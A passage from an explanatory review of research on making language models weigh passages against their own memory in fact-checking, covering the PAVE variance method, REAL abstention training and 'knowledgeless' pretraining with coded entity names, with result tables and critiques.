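Now suppose the passage is false but convincing, and the probability is 0.2 in all five runs with evidence. Both JSD values are 0, so Δ is 0 and the software follows the passage. Because JSD can't be negative, the software follows the evidence whenever the answers with evidence are steady, no matter how steady the answers from memory were. It can catch a false passage only if the model's answers with that passage vary between runs. In the researchers' example about students arrested on campus, a misleading passage changed all ten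 answers, and this method would probably have accepted it.

The test used two-way claims, where random guessing gets 50%. The last column comes from PAVE's main test:

| | Accuracy with false evidence | Accuracy with correct evidence | Average | Average of the best rival method | Accuracy with no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.8% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 61.5% | 87.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 59.0% | 65.2% | 62.1% | 58.1% | 61.3% |
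| GPT-4o-mini | 55.4% | 67.1% | 61.3% | 61.1% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.1% | 65.0% | 58.1% | 62.2% | 60.0% |
| Phi-4 | 52.4% | 63.6% | 58.0% | 59.6% | 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.2% | 63.0% | 57.1% | 50.5% | 14.7% |

The method had the best average for four of the six models, though its lead for GPT-4o-mini was only 0.1 points. The best alternative was usually a method that has the model first judge whether the evidence is correct.

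Unlike most of the methods here, this one is meant to help models judge evidence, and the researchers scored it against the truth. But with false evidence, several models were only slightly more accurate than guessing. The published comparison also omits a baseline that always keeps the model's prior answer, which would score the same with true and false evidence. If the claims resemble those in the main test, that baseline would have scored higher than the method for Qwen (by almost 25 points), GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. The method also needs ten runs per claim instead of one, although the researchers found that three runs of each kind worked nearly as well.

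### Fine-tuning with the evidence removed

In *CUB*, fine-tuning raised Qwen's agreement with the fact-checkers' verdicts on DRUID from 54.1% to 78.6%, but lowered its agreement with the passages from about 70% to about 50%. The fine-tuned model rarely answered "none" when a passage was insufficient. It had been trained to give its own answer when a passage didn't help. About three-quarters of the conflicting group have the verdict "false", so a model inclined to answer "false" would often match the verdict without using the passage.

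REAL, which Deng and colleagues published in September 2026, trains models to do the reverse and abstain when evidence is missing. It uses each claim twice:

1. The researchers take a claim from FEVER with its numbered sentences, some of which annotators marked as evidence.
2. Three other models look for evidence that the annotators missed, and the researchers add any sentence that most of them pick.
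3. They make a copy of the text with all of this evidence deleted.
4. From the full text, the model learns to give the right verdict and cite the evidence. From the copy, it learns to answer "not enough information" and cite nothing.

The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the sum of two terms:

L = −log P(right verdict and evidence | claim, full text) − log P("not enough information", no citation | claim, text without evidence)

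Suppose a model gives the right response a probability of 0.9 with the full text but only 0.2 without the evidence, when it should abstain. The two loss terms, using natural logarithms, are then 0.11 and 1.61, so training almost entirely pushes the model to learn to abstain. Ordinary fine-tuning has only the first term, so it never penalises a model for repeating a verdict when the evidence is removed.

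Each cell below gives accuracy with the full text, then immediate sensitivity, the share of that accuracy lost when the researchers delete the sentences the model cited:

| | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 / 43.8 | 82.7 / 47.7 | 69.4 / 37.1 | 83.1 / 44.7 |
| With ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 / 10.8 | 90.0 / 9.8 | 84.5 / 3.9 | 87.9 / 9.2 |
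| With REAL | 95.7 / 99.1 | 89.4 / 92.2 | 74.9 / 95.6 | 88.9 / 92.6 |

All the training data came from FEVER, so the high sensitivity on the other three datasets shows that the effect of training extends to new subjects. REAL had similar effects on Qwen2.5 7B.

Deng and colleagues' claim that REAL doesn't sacrifice performance is true compared with the original Llama, but on Climate-FEVER, REAL was almost 10 points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the verdicts it lost had little basis in the text. If a verdict counts only when the model also cites at least one marked sentence, REAL leads ordinary fine-tuning by 68.7% to 61.9%. But the extra evidence from step 2 also helps here. A version trained with that evidence but without the deleted copies scored 74.9% on the same measure, so learning to abstain seems to have made the model miss some well-supported verdicts.

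REAL makes a model better at recognising when the text doesn't settle a claim. The researchers tested this with the same kind of deletion they used in training, and they didn't test false evidence. REAL trains a model to make its verdict depend on the text, and nothing in the loss trains it to doubt a passage, so it might well accept a false passage more readily than the original model would.

### Pretraining without names

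A more radical approach is to keep most facts out of the model's memory. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (July 2026) trained models on text in which software had replaced the names of people, places and other entities with codes. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would become something like "PERSON184 was born in GPE27", where GPE stands for a country or city. A name keeps the same code within a document but gets a new one in the next, so the model can learn how sentences about birthplaces work without learning where Curie was born. The software missed roughly 13% of names and did not replace numbers or dates.

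When someone asks a question, the software replaces the names in the question and the passage, the model answers in codes, and the software restores the names. The researchers trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, one on ordinary text and one on the coded version, then fine-tuned both on each task. These are the results for a pair with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens:

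| | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (facts), no passage | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| SQuAD, no passage | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| LAMA, with passage | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| SQuAD, with passage | 49.8% | 56.7% |
| Natural Questions, with passage | 25.9% | 30.6% |
| FEVER, with evidence (F1) | 86.0 | 95.1 |

The knowledgeless model lost nearly all its recall but became better at using a passage. Other ways of damaging the training text that Cohen and colleagues tried, such as masking random words or shuffling names, brought only marginal gains. Some of the improvement may still come from the format, since copying a code from a passage could be easier than copying a long name.

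The researchers then had a pair of models trained on 10 billion tokens answer from passages returned by a simple Wikipedia search. On Natural Questions, the knowledgeless model scored 44.9 and abstained on 19% of questions, while the ordinary one scored 35.7 and abstained on 11%. The paper reports relative gains of 20% to 25% with search, which fits the two question-answering datasets, but the gain on FEVER was about 6%. When the models could decide whether to search, the knowledgeless one searched more often and gave fewer unsupported answers.

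These models are very small by current standards and had very little training, so it isn't clear whether a large model could lose its memory for names and keep its other abilities. The drawback in everyday use is that such a model can't answer a simple question about a famous person without a search.

It also can't show persistence on facts about names, because it hasn't learned the right answers. If a passage gives Néma as the capital of France, the model's input states only that one code is the capital of another, which contradicts nothing it has learned. It might still reject a claim that wood is magnetic, since "wood" isn't a name and the training text would still contain facts about it.
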